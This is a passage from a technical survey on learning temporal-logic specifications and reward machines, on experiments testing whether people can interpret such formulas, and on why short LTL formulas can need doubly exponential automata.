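In their example, an agent has to avoid lava and reach a charging tile. The wind pushes it into water, and it then makes a detour to a drying tile. If the task were only to charge without touching lava, this detour would be surprising, because a more direct route was open. The algorithm locates such a point as follows:

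1. It samples a small DFA that is consistent with the labels guessed so far.
2. It computes how an agent pursuing that DFA would probably act, and finds where the demonstration departs most tellingly from this.
3. It generates an alternative run that branches off there, and flips the verdict of the DFA on that run.
4. It adds the run and its new label to the examples and starts again.

Here, the algorithm labels the direct route to the charger as a failure. The next DFA has to reject that route, so it needs a state to record that the agent is wet. The algorithm can also guess that a route succeeds, which makes a risky action by the demonstrator look more reasonable. Since any guess may be wrong, it periodically returns to one of the better candidates found so far. It ranks candidates by the size of the DFA plus the surprise of the demonstrations (the negative logarithm of their probability),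 so a larger DFA ranks better only if it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable.

The algorithm found a probable DFA with the drying rule in fewer than six rounds when given one unfinished demonstration and the knowledge that the agent must charge and avoid lava. With two complete demonstrations and no such knowledge, it also learned the ban on lava, after about 15 rounds. The rounds are slow because each new DFA requires a new plan. The two runs took 353 and 542 seconds on an 8 × 8 grid.

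The algorithm needs a model of the environment to determine what is surprising, and it can learn only from choices available in that environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that if a task bans a kind of tile and the grid contains none, no demonstration can reveal the ban. Their learned DFAs also differed from the true one in places, mostly where the grid and the planning horizon kept the difference from showing.

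### Learning a reward machine during training

In reinforcement learning, the environment can take over the teacher's role, because the rewards show whether the current machine is right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) describe a loop from JIRP, an earlier method. The learner starts with a single-state reward machine and trains a policy with it. Whenever the environment gives a reward that the machine does not predict, the learner stores that run as a counterexample, computes a new machine consistent with all the stored runs, and restarts the training. The loop resembles L*, except that the agent has to come across the counterexamples itself, so an agent that never reaches c in the right order never learns that doing so is rewarded.

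JIRP needs a labelling function, but Krug and Neider remove this requirement by letting the transitions test the raw state directly, for example whether the robot's coordinates lie within a certain range. The user supplies the possible tests or templates for them, and the learner works out the rest of the machine. In their experiments, this approach matched the results of methods with a labelling function. It suits environments whose raw state consists of a few meaningful numbers, because a range of coordinates is much easier to write down than a test on the pixels of an image.

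### When the labels are noisy

Even an accurate detector can mislead a learner if the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. Suppose a sensor is correct 99% of the time, both in cells with coffee and in cells without it. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65%, because the 106 cells without coffee create so many chances for a false alarm.

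Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps these probabilities instead of rounding them to true or false. From each recorded run, it samples ten traces that could have produced the readings. A logic-based learner then looks for the reward machine with the lowest total of length plus a penalty for each sampled trace that the machine fails to explain. Unlikely traces carry small penalties, so the learner can ignore them. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each state of the machine, and the method learns a new machine when these probabilities fit the outcomes of the runs too poorly. Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain when it has succeeded or failed.

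One test task, fetching coffee and mail in either order and then going to the office, has the same structure as the running example without the ban. Parac and colleagues set the sensors so that a detection was correct with probability 100%, 90% or 80%. At all three levels, agents that learned their own machine did about as well as agents given a correct handwritten one, though they took longer to reach that performance. An older method that treated every reading as correct did well without noise but much worse with it. Recurrent neural networks, which have memory but no explicit machine, did not solve the task at any level.

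Longer tasks are harder. When each detection had an 80% chance of being genuine, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, but performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five. Five such detections are all genuine only about a third of the time, so correct examples of the whole sequence become scarce. The learner's share of the computing time also rises, from below 1% for the coffee tasks to an average of 27% for four places at the 80% level, with a worst case of 75%.

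In one experiment with noise on all the sensors, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, small probabilities of false detections added up over a run until the agent wrongly treated the task as finished. This happened more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that works well for training an agent under noise may therefore not be an accurate description of the task.

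### Learning without labels

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine without being given labels or rewards. The learner is given only the cells an agent passes through and how the agent acts after each history. If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two histories, its memory must differ, so the histories must lead to different states of the reward machine. A SAT solver searches for a labelling function and a machine that satisfy these constraints.

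They prove that histories are always long enough if their length equals the number of cells times the square of the largest number of machine states allowed, which is 256 steps for 16 cells and four states. In their tests, nine steps were enough, but even histories of that length produced 414 million pairs of histories that must lead to different states.

The learner needs fewer pairs if it chooses them carefully. It starts with short histories, samples some of the machines that are still possible, and looks for pairs on which about half of these machines disagree with the rest. On a task of patrolling four rooms in order, this reduced the number of pairs to 292,000 and the average running time from 7,186 to 3,545 seconds. In both cases the learner recovered the correct machine and labels, apart from their names. All the tests used 4 × 4 grids, and the learner had access to the agent's exact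 action probabilities, which in practice it would have to estimate from many runs.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) uses a neural network to learn symbols from images, and replaces every discrete part of a reward machine with probabilities. The network assigns each image a probability for each symbol, and a table gives the probability of each next state for every state and symbol. For example, if the machine is in the start state with probability 1, and the image shows *a* with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, a table that matches the task gives a probability of 0.9 for moving to got-a and 0.1 for staying in start. Because these probabilities change smoothly, ordinary gradient training can adjust the network and the table together until the model predicts the rewards. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so that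 the result approaches a deterministic machine.

Dewidar and Umili tested the model on tasks involving visits, sequences and bans, with the agent's position given either as coordinates or as a 64 × 64 pixel image. Agents with the learned machine generally collected more reward than agents with recurrent networks. The advantage was largest for tasks with bans, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate penalty for each violation. However, the model received the correct number of symbols, five, which a learner in a new environment would not know. Models with 5 and with 30 states collected almost the same reward, so high reward is weak evidence that the model has found a compact automaton for the task.

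## Whether people can read learned specifications

Researchers often justify learning a formula or an automaton, instead of a neural network, by saying that people can interpret the result. "Interpretable" can mean at least four things here, and a specification can have some of these properties without the others:

- The symbols have stated meanings. In the running example, h stands for a particular place, whereas a single weight in a neural network rarely stands for anything a person could name.
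- A program can check the specification. Software can monitor a run against it, or find a trace on which two versions of it disagree.
- A person can edit the specification, for instance by deleting G ¬h to lift the ban on h.
- A person can predict which behaviour the specification allows, for instance whether a robot that passes through c on its way to a can still succeed.

Editing a formula depends partly on predicting what it allows. Suppose someone wants to make the visit to a optional and deletes F a from the task formula. The task stays the same, because ¬c U a still requires the robot to reach a. An editor who can't predict what the remaining formula allows would need a program to notice this.

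Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which asks whether those requirements are what people want. Programs can do much of the verification, but validation needs a person to compare what the specification allows with what they intended. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the ability to predict behaviour as the kind of interpretability that validation requires.

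### From exact symbols to human understanding

Papers that claim interpretability almost never state their argument for it, as Hurley and colleagues point out. Their guess at the argument, with the exactness of the logic written as a separate premise, runs roughly as follows:

1. Each symbol stands for something that people recognise.
2. The semantics determines exactly which traces satisfy the specification.
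3. The specification is small enough to read.
4. Therefore, people can understand what the specification allows.

Premise 1 is true when a person has chosen the propositions, but familiar symbols can mislead. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) studied how people reason about specifications in Z, a mathematical notation for describing software. The results suggested that a specification's subject matter affects the inferences people draw from it. For example, if a formula mentions "pickup" and "deliver", a reader may assume that the delivery comes second, although F pickup ∧ F deliver allows either order.

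Premise 2 is true of both LTLf and automata, and it is why programs can check them. But it doesn't show that people can understand them. Ho Chit Siu, who led one of the experiments below, told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with human interpretability.

Premise 3 often holds for learned formulas, since many learners search for the smallest one. A small formula can still have complicated consequences, as with ten response rules that need an automaton of 1,024 states. The smallest formula also isn't always the clearest. For example, ¬c U a and F a ∧ (¬c U a) are equivalent, and a learner that minimises size will return the first. But the second is clearer to a reader who forgets that U (until) requires a to happen, because F a states that requirement explicitly.

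Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people can work out in their heads what the exact semantics implies. Only experiments with readers can settle that. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked for such experiments in papers from 2012 to 2022, using a Web of Science search for temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that formal specifications are interpretable. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method, and none asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the specifications. A single search in one database will have missed some work, but zero out of 25 leaves little doubt that papers usually don't test such claims on other people.

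### Signal temporal logic

Siu's group then ran an experiment of its own, using signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for quantities that vary over time. The basic statements of STL compare a measured quantity with a number. For example, d > 1 could mean that the robot is more than one space from the nearest opponent. Each temporal operator carries a time interval, counted from the current time t:

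- G[m,n] φ holds if φ holds at every time from t + m to t + n.
- F[m,n] φ holds if φ holds at some time in that range.
- φ U[m,n] ψ holds if ψ holds at some time in that range and φ holds from t until then.

(An appendix to the paper by Hurley and colleagues swaps the two arguments of until, the same slip as in De Giacomo and Vardi's informal gloss. Their experiment didn't use the operator.)

If g is the distance to the goal, G[0,30] (d > 1) ∧ F[0,30] (g < 1) requires the robot to stay clear of opponents for 30 steps and to get close to the goal at some point during that time. When temporal operators are nested, the upper bounds of their intervals add up. For example, F[0,10] G[0,5] (d > 1) requires that, starting at some point within the next ten steps, the robot stays clear for five more steps, so the formula can depend on the value of d at any step up to 15.

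STL suits learning from sensor recordings, but the numbers a learner finds can be hard to relate to a task. Siu and colleagues quote one learned formula from the literature that includes G[470,491] (z < 1.69). This requires z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, but a reader may not be able to tell why anyone would want that.

### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults whether a specification guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any stationary red players. A specification counted as valid only if blue won under every plan that satisfied it. A rule to avoid red and reach the flag would be invalid, for example, because blue could satisfy it without bringing the flag home.

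Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the rest came from research groups in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic. They learned the rules and the notation, did practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. For each case they chose one of three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the specification, or invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose. They earned extra money for correct answers.

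Participants saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, a version that replaced the symbols with English words and put each statement on its own indented line, and a decision tree.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 answers right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%, more than the average participant. (Participants didn't know this proportion.)

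People more often made the more dangerous error, which was to accept a specification that allowed blue to lose. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong significantly more often than right about invalid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if no losing plan satisfies it.

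Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification had a significant effect on accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. The experiment shows that people can fail on short specifications, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant. The specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols, with two to four levels of nesting, and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex ones.

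Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (correlation 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. This is a problem for any procedure that relies on experts to say when they are unsure.

### Making people draw example runs

One possible remedy is to have people work with a specification instead of only looking at it. Teachers call this active learning, which is unrelated to the machine-learning technique of the same name. Hurley and colleagues tested it on 55 adults with a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time only as valid or invalid.

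A control group answered without drawing runs. Before answering, participants in the other two groups had to draw runs on the grid that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning runs to answer "valid" or one losing run to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program also rejected any run that violated the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
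| control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| drawing runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| drawing runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall accuracy was 65%, better than chance, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The groups were small, with 13 to 15 people each after eight who had given up were excluded. Calculated from the reported averages and spreads, a 95% confidence interval for the gain from drawing with feedback is about −6 to +16 percentage points. Drawing with feedback could still have a useful benefit, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it does. The experiment also covered only one session, while much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses that last a semester or more.

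One possible reason for this result is that a single losing run that satisfies the specification proves it invalid, while three winning runs prove very little about all the others. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew violated the specification. When the specification was invalid, these runs accompanied right answers more often than wrong ones. Some people thus seem to have correctly judged the specification invalid from a run that violated it and so wasn't a counterexample, while others drew winning runs that satisfied it and wrongly concluded that it was valid.

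One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If the robot had no way to get tagged, the participant only had to check the time limit. A program would also check the specification this way, by searching for a losing run.

The scores of 45% in the first experiment and 65% in the second aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 33% with three answers and 50% with two. If participants either knew an answer or guessed evenly, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Even this comparison is rough, because participants in the first experiment favoured "valid" when guessing. They could also lose a point by giving the wrong reason for an invalid specification, which was impossible in the second.

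The second experiment also differed from the first in using longer formulas, with 43 to 97 symbols, and in leaving people who gave up out of its results. Its participants' accuracy didn't depend significantly on whether the specification was valid, so the tendency to approve invalid specifications may be less general than the first experiment suggests.

### Reading one formula at a time

Studies of LTL have asked easier questions, such as what a single formula means or whether a particular trace satisfies it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the work in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic. Over two years, they surveyed students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before. When translating formulas into English, the researchers got 15%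 wrong, and two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong. Translating English sentences into formulas was harder. The researchers got 28% wrong, and both student groups got 47% wrong.

In the 2024 follow-up, Greenman and colleagues tested LTLf with two classes of a university course that uses it and with researchers connected with a symposium on finite-trace logics. They also gave students in an embedded systems course a set of LTL questions before any lecture on the logic and a harder set afterwards. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

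| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| LTLf students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| LTLf researchers | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| LTL beginners, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| LTL beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The researchers did worse than the students taking the LTLf course, but this is probably weak evidence about expertise, because many of the researchers answered during a short session at the symposium, while the students had recently practised the same kind of question for homework.

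In every group, people were best at judging traces and worst at writing formulas. This is mildly encouraging for learned specifications, because people have to read them but not write them. However, the formulas were short, and a complete specification combines several, so people can do well on single formulas and still misread whole specifications. For example, if a reader has an independent 15% chance of misunderstanding each part of a six-part specification, the chance of reading all six correctly is only 38%. This calculation is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent. Someone who misunderstands an operator will tend to misunderstand it everywhere.

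Many errors follow patterns. Nine of the eleven students who explained their reasoning aloud in the 2022 study mistook until for weak until, so they thought that red U blue could be true even if blue never came on. Some people also added an "always" that wasn't there, reading red → XXX red as a rule for every step of the trace when it concerns only the first.

Another error shows up when people describe a light that is red exactly once. Both students and researchers wrote

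F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This formula is also true if red comes on several times, because the last time satisfies it. The writers seem to have assumed that F refers to the first red step. On infinite traces, a correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

Finite traces add their own traps. In the 2024 study, people had to describe

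G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

On finite traces, the formula means that red never comes on, because each red step requires another red step two steps later, which is impossible in a trace that ends. One answer instead explained that after every red step the light goes off and then on again, and that the trace needs at least three steps. Seven answers contained this kind of error. A learner could easily return a formula like this from recordings of a blinking light if it treated them as infinite, and someone who then used the formula for finite runs would be requiring that the light never come on.

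*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor based on the catalogue of errors. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common error was again to assume an "always" that wasn't there. The tutor gives people more questions on whatever they have got wrong before, and most of its wrong options come from the catalogue, so these figures aren't estimates for readers in general. When a user picks a wrong formula, the tutor shows a trace that satisfies either that formula or the right one, but not both.

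### Named patterns and diagrams

The English version in the capture-the-flag experiment replaced each symbol with a word but kept the formula's structure, so readers still had to work out how the operators fit together. A named pattern, such as "b responds to a", replaces the structure too. Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, compared such patterns with LTL and with a language for monitoring streams of events. In two experiments with a total of 216 participants, the patterns were the easiest to understand and LTL the hardest. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 participants write specifications in the same three notations, and the specifications written with patterns were more correct overall.

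Templates may therefore help human readers as well as learning algorithms. A learner that builds its formula from bans, sub-goals and orderings, as Shah and colleagues' method does, can present the result as a list of named requirements and identify the one that a rejected run violated. For a rule that matches no pattern, Newcomb and Ochoa had language models write a short explanation linking the parts of each formula to the parts of the original requirement. They also discuss a tool that draws formulas as timelines. However, a model that has mistranslated a requirement may explain what the requirement meant instead of what the formula means.

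No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can predict behaviour from the diagram of a task automaton or a reward machine. *How Understandable Are Pattern-based Behavioral Constraints for Novice Software Designers?* comes closest, with an experiment in which 116 participants worked with graphical and textual constraints. But its diagrams were in Declare, a language for business processes that shows constraints between activities rather than the states and transitions of an automaton.

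The results for STL may not carry over to automata. To check a trace against the six-state table, a reader looks up one row at a time and never has to work out the scope of an operator or add up intervals. The reader can also easily see that no input leads out of the failed state. But the table is much easier to follow because a person gave the states names such as "got-a" and "both". A learner returns states numbered 0 to 5, and the reader has to work out what each state means about the trace so far. An automaton with 1,024 states would be too large to read as a table, even if its formula has only ten parts.

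### How much a reader needs to check

Defenders can also object that the game experiments set an unusually hard task. Participants had to decide whether every plan that a specification allowed on a particular map would win. Someone who only wants to confirm that a learned formula bans h, or to remove that ban, needs to do much less. The LTL studies partly support this objection, since trained readers described most single formulas correctly.

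Siu and colleagues answer that people who approve a robot's rules have to do something close to the harder task, because they need to know what the rules permit as well as what each one means. This is fair for validation, but the condition for winning in the experiments was exact, so a program could have searched for a losing plan directly. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the condition as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as watching out for cyclists. It therefore makes sense in practice to leave exact questions to a program and ask people only about the behaviour it finds.

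### Showing traces instead of formulas

A person can judge a run without reading any logic. To find out whether an early visit to c should make a run fail, a program can have a person label the run c, a, b, c as acceptable or not. Roy and Huang choose their questions this way, but leave a study with human users to future work. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people edge cases, which are runs that only just satisfy the specification. STL is useful here because it can also measure how much a run satisfies a formula by. If the rule is d > 1, where d is the distance to an opponent, the margin is d − 1, so a run that passes 1.1 spaces from an opponent satisfies the rule by only 0.1.

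A finite set of labelled traces could replace a formula if no other formula of the same kind fit them, counting equivalent formulas as one. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) examines when such a set exists. For most kinds of formula, none exists on finite traces. Take F a and any finite set of examples, and let n be the length of the longest one. The formula "a within the first n steps" agrees with F a on every example, but it rejects a trace in which the robot arrives later. Adding a longer example rules out this formula but not the same formula with a larger n.

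The same problem arises even without operators that count steps. If a and b can hold at the same step, F(a ∧ b) requires a step at which both do. Its rivals have the form F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F(a ∧ …))), which is satisfied by a single step with both, but also by a long enough alternation between a and b. For any finite set of examples of F(a ∧ b), a sufficiently long rival fits them all. Ten Cate and colleagues determine exactly which combinations of operators avoid this problem, and even the combination of F and "and" does not.

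A limit on size removes the difficulty, because it leaves only finitely many rivals up to equivalence, and one trace is enough to exclude each. The same is true of automata. Angluin proved that any DFA that agrees with the finished L* table but is not equivalent to the DFA the table defines must have more states. The table's 280 verdicts for the running example therefore identify the task among all DFAs with at most six states. But nobody would want to read 280 verdicts, and the guarantee holds only if the task fits within the assumed limit.

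ten Cate and colleagues also propose schematic examples, in which one pattern represents infinitely many traces. If none* means any number of empty steps, the pattern none*, a, none*, b, none*, c covers every run that visits a, b and c in that order, with pauses of any length before each visit. A finite set of such patterns identifies any formula built from propositions with "and", "or" and XF. This covers goal sequences, but not the running example, whose bans need negation.

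### Explaining one verdict

People often want to know only why a particular run failed. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of observations that guarantees the verdict however the rest of the trace changes. A contrastive explanation is a set of observations that, if changed, could reverse the verdict. Both should be minimal, with no unnecessary observations.

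For example, the running task rejects the trace a, none, c, b, c. If each step counts as one observation, the abductive explanation consists of steps 2 and 3. With "none" at step 2 and c at step 3, only step 1 is left for visiting a and b before c, and the robot can't visit both in one step. Steps 2 and 3 are also each a contrastive explanation, because the run would have succeeded if the robot had visited b at step 2 or stayed away from c at step 3. Each abductive explanation must share at least one observation with every contrastive one, since otherwise changing the contrastive observations could reverse the verdict while leaving the observations that are supposed to guarantee it unchanged.

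*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) develops similar explanations for systems that keep responding to their environment. It also defines a temporal version, which can describe many explanations at once symbolically.

Contrastive explanations can also compare groups of runs. In 2019, Joseph Kim, Christian Muise and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method that infers LTL formulas that are true of one set of plans and false of another. F a ∧ F b is such a formula for the four runs from the junction. It describes the whole task poorly because it leaves out c and h, but it explains why two of the runs succeeded and two failed.

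The table of LTL errors gives some reason to expect that traces will work better than formulas, because judging a trace was the easiest task in every group. Deciding whether a run is acceptable should be easier still, since it doesn't involve a formula. But a few traces can also give false confidence. The people who drew three winning runs and approved an unsafe specification had not drawn a run that showed the unsafe behaviour. The usefulness of traces therefore depends heavily on how a program chooses them, and the effect of that choice on human judgement still needs testing.

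### A readable task and an unreadable policy

Participants in the game experiments could assume that the robot followed its rules exactly, but a trained agent may not follow its specification. The formula or reward machine specifies the task, while the agent's actions usually come from a neural network that has learned to collect the reward and may have learned badly. In the bridge-building experiments of Varricchione and colleagues, an agent with a clear plan to use an iron bridge never finished. A person who reads "never touch h" in the specification learns what the designers wanted the agent to do. Checking whether the agent does so requires verifying the policy or monitoring its runs, and both methods also rely on a labelling function that recognises h.

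The symbols may also lack a meaning. The neural reward machines of Dewidar and Umili learn their symbols from images, so a finished machine may move from state 0 to state 2 on symbol 3. Premise 1 then no longer holds, even though the machine can be small and its semantics exact. A person could guess from the images that the network assigns to symbol 3 that it means "at the door", but this would be wrong if the network had learned to recognise the colour of the floor in front of the door.

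## Why a short formula can need a huge automaton

A short formula can have a DFA too large to store. Each additional unordered sub-goal doubles the number of states. For some other formulas, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with formula size n, roughly as 2^(2^n). Two separate steps of the standard translation each contribute one exponential, and the formula F(a ∧ XF b), which requires a and later b, is enough to show how both steps work.

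### Rewriting the formula after each input

After reading one input, a translator can rewrite a formula into the condition that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, give these rules, where φ′ stands for the result of rewriting φ:

- A proposition becomes true if it holds in the input, and false otherwise.
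- φ ∧ ψ becomes φ′ ∧ ψ′, and φ ∨ ψ becomes φ′ ∨ ψ′.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ, because φ can hold now or later.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ, because φ must hold now and later.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ φ U ψ).

The rules are for infinite traces. On a finite trace, X φ must be false at the last step, so De Giacomo and Vardi add a proposition that marks this step and makes X φ false there.

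Let T stand for F(a ∧ XF b). If the first input is a, the part in brackets becomes "true and F b", which is F b, so T becomes F b ∨ T. On any other input the bracket becomes false and T stays as it was. Continuing in this way gives only three different formulas:

| Still to satisfy | after a | after b | after anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | F b ∨ T | T | T |
| F b ∨ T | F b ∨ T | true | F b ∨ T |
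| true | true | true | true |

This table is already a DFA, with the three formulas as its states and "true" as the accepting state. The tool ltlfsynt builds automata in much the same way. According to *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026), it uses formulas as states and records on each transition whether the trace may end there.

Every formula that rewriting produces combines, with "and" and "or", subformulas of the original that are propositions or begin with a temporal operator. Sickert and colleagues conclude that n such subformulas allow at most 2^(2^n) different results, the number of true/false functions of n variables. T has five such subformulas (a, b, F b, XF b and T itself), so the limit is 2^32, or over four billion, but only three results occur.

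### Where the two exponentials come from

The method of De Giacomo and Vardi has two steps. The first builds an NFA whose states are sets of subformulas, and the rest of the trace must satisfy every formula in the current set. Whenever rewriting produces an "or", the NFA can take either branch. From {T}, an input a leads either to {F b}, if this a is used to satisfy T, or back to {T}, if a later a is used. From {F b}, an input b leads to the empty set, where the NFA accepts because no formulas remain to be satisfied. Since n subformulas have 2^n subsets, the NFA can have up to 2^n states, which is the first exponential increase in size.

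The second step is the subset construction, which tracks all the states the NFA could be in. On the trace a, b, a it goes as follows:

| Read so far | Possible NFA states |
|---|---|
| nothing | {T} |
| a | {T}, {F b} |
| a, b | {T}, the empty set |
| a, b, a | {T}, {F b}, the empty set |

Each row is one state of the DFA. The last two rows both contain the empty set, which the NFA never has to leave, so they accept every continuation and can merge. That leaves the same three states as before. In general, an NFA with N states converts to a DFA with at most 2^N states. If N is 2^n, the limit is 2^(2^n).

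Limits like these could simply be loose. The first exponential is real, however, because n unordered sub-goals need 2^n states even in an NFA.

The second is real too, as shown by the rule that a must hold k steps from the end, counting the last step as the first. In LTLf this is F(a ∧ X…X ¬X true), with k − 1 next operators before ¬X true, which holds only at the last step. An NFA needs only k + 1 states. It stays in its start state until it picks one a, then counts the remaining steps. A DFA has no information about when the trace will end, so it has to store whether a held at each of the last k steps.

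If two histories of k steps differ in whether a holds at step i, adding i − 1 empty steps to the end of each makes step i the k-th from last, so only one of the traces satisfies the rule. The DFA therefore needs a different state for each of the 2^k patterns of a. For k = 20, the NFA has 21 states and the DFA has 1,048,576.

### A list that the automaton has to store

A doubly exponential DFA requires both effects at once. Suppose a robot at a door receives a list of expected visitors' badge numbers, each n binary digits long, and then reads the badge of one person who arrives. The task is fulfilled if that person's number is on the list. The propositions are 0, 1, "item" (before each number on the list) and "check" (before the final number), and exactly one holds at each step. Computer scientists usually write "item" as # and "check" as $.

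With n = 3, this trace fulfils the task, because 100 is on the list:

item, 0, 1, 1, item, 1, 0, 0, check, 1, 0, 0

It would fail if the final number were 110. Writing Xⁱ for i next operators in a row, the formula is

F(item ∧ M₁ ∧ M₂ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ)

where each Mᵢ compares one digit:

Mᵢ = (Xⁱ 0 ∧ F(check ∧ Xⁱ 0)) ∨ (Xⁱ 1 ∧ F(check ∧ Xⁱ 1))

The outer F means that some number on the list must satisfy M₁ to Mₙ, so all its digits must match those after "check". The formula is written for traces with one "check" followed by n digits and then the end. An extra part can enforce this format, and its length grows only in proportion to n.

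Written out, the formula has 2n² + 16n + 2 symbols, which is quadratic in n because the i-th comparison needs chains of i next operators.

If two histories stop just before "check" and list different sets of numbers, some number w appears on one list but not the other. When both histories continue with "check" and then w, one trace fulfils the task and the other fails. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the two histories must lead to different states. There are 2^n possible numbers and 2^(2^n) sets of them, so every DFA for the task has at least 2^(2^n) states.

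An NFA needs far fewer states because it can pick one number from the list, store only that, and compare it with the final one. This takes 2^(n+2) − 1 states, or 127 for n = 5. The first exponential comes from storing one number out of 2^n, and the second from having to store a whole set of them.

Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) computed the smallest deterministic automata for an infinite-trace version of this formula. The table lists their results beside the lower bound.

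| n | Symbols in the formula | States needed at least | Smallest automaton computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 42 | 16 | 106 |
| 3 | 68 | 256 | 3,057 |
| 4 | 98 | 65,536 | out of memory |
| 5 | 132 | 4,294,967,296 | not attempted |

The computed automata are larger than the bound because they also have to track the digits of the number they are reading and check the format.

### How tight the bound is

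Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi had used such a formula, with quadratic length, to prove a lower bound on the automaton's size. In terms of the formula's length ℓ, this bound is only about 2^(2^√ℓ), which left a gap below the known upper bound of 2^(2^O(ℓ)), where O(ℓ) means at most a constant times ℓ. *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* (Kupferman and Rosenberg, 2010) closed the gap by shortening the formula.

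Labeling each digit with its position allows a shorter formula. The third digit, for example, becomes either "0 in place 3" or "1 in place 3", so a formula can find it by its label instead of counting three steps from the marker. Each comparison then has a fixed length, and the whole formula grows in proportion to n. This raises the lower bound to 2^(2^Ω(ℓ)), where Ω(ℓ) means at least a constant times ℓ, which matches the upper bound.

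The labels require more symbols as n grows. To keep the alphabet fixed at six letters, Kupferman and Rosenberg write each position in binary before the digit, which makes the formula's length proportional to n log n. They leave open whether a fixed alphabet allows a shorter formula. The question does not arise if one counts each repeated subformula only once, as Neider and Gavran do when they learn formulas. Even the quadratic formula then has only 10n + 5 subformulas, because X² 0 and X 0 are already counted as parts of X³ 0.

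Tourneur and Duret-Lutz found several mistakes in the published formulas when they added them to Spot, a software library for temporal logic. Because of one mistake, the formula never compared the final number with the list, which was its main requirement. The mistake was in a part of the form F(# ∧ (… U #)), which is true as soon as # holds. The corrected formulas have essentially the same length, and the theorem still holds.

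A large automaton can also increase the number of examples used to identify a formula. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that some formulas of length linear in n need DFAs with at least 2^(2^n) states, and that a set of labelled traces derived from such a DFA is also doubly exponential in size. They leave open whether a method that avoids the automaton could find a smaller set.

### What infinite traces add

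Robots that patrol indefinitely need specifications over infinite traces. A formula still translates into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton of at most exponential size, but making that automaton deterministic is harder because the subset construction no longer works.

The formula F G a, which requires a to hold at every step from some point on, shows the problem. A Büchi automaton for it can wait in one state and then move at some point to an accepting state, where it can stay only while a holds. If a holds at every other step of a trace, the set of possible states includes the accepting state after every a. An automaton whose states are these sets would visit sets containing the accepting state infinitely often, so it would wrongly accept the trace. The original automaton rejects it because each visit to the accepting state belongs to a different path, which ends at the next step.

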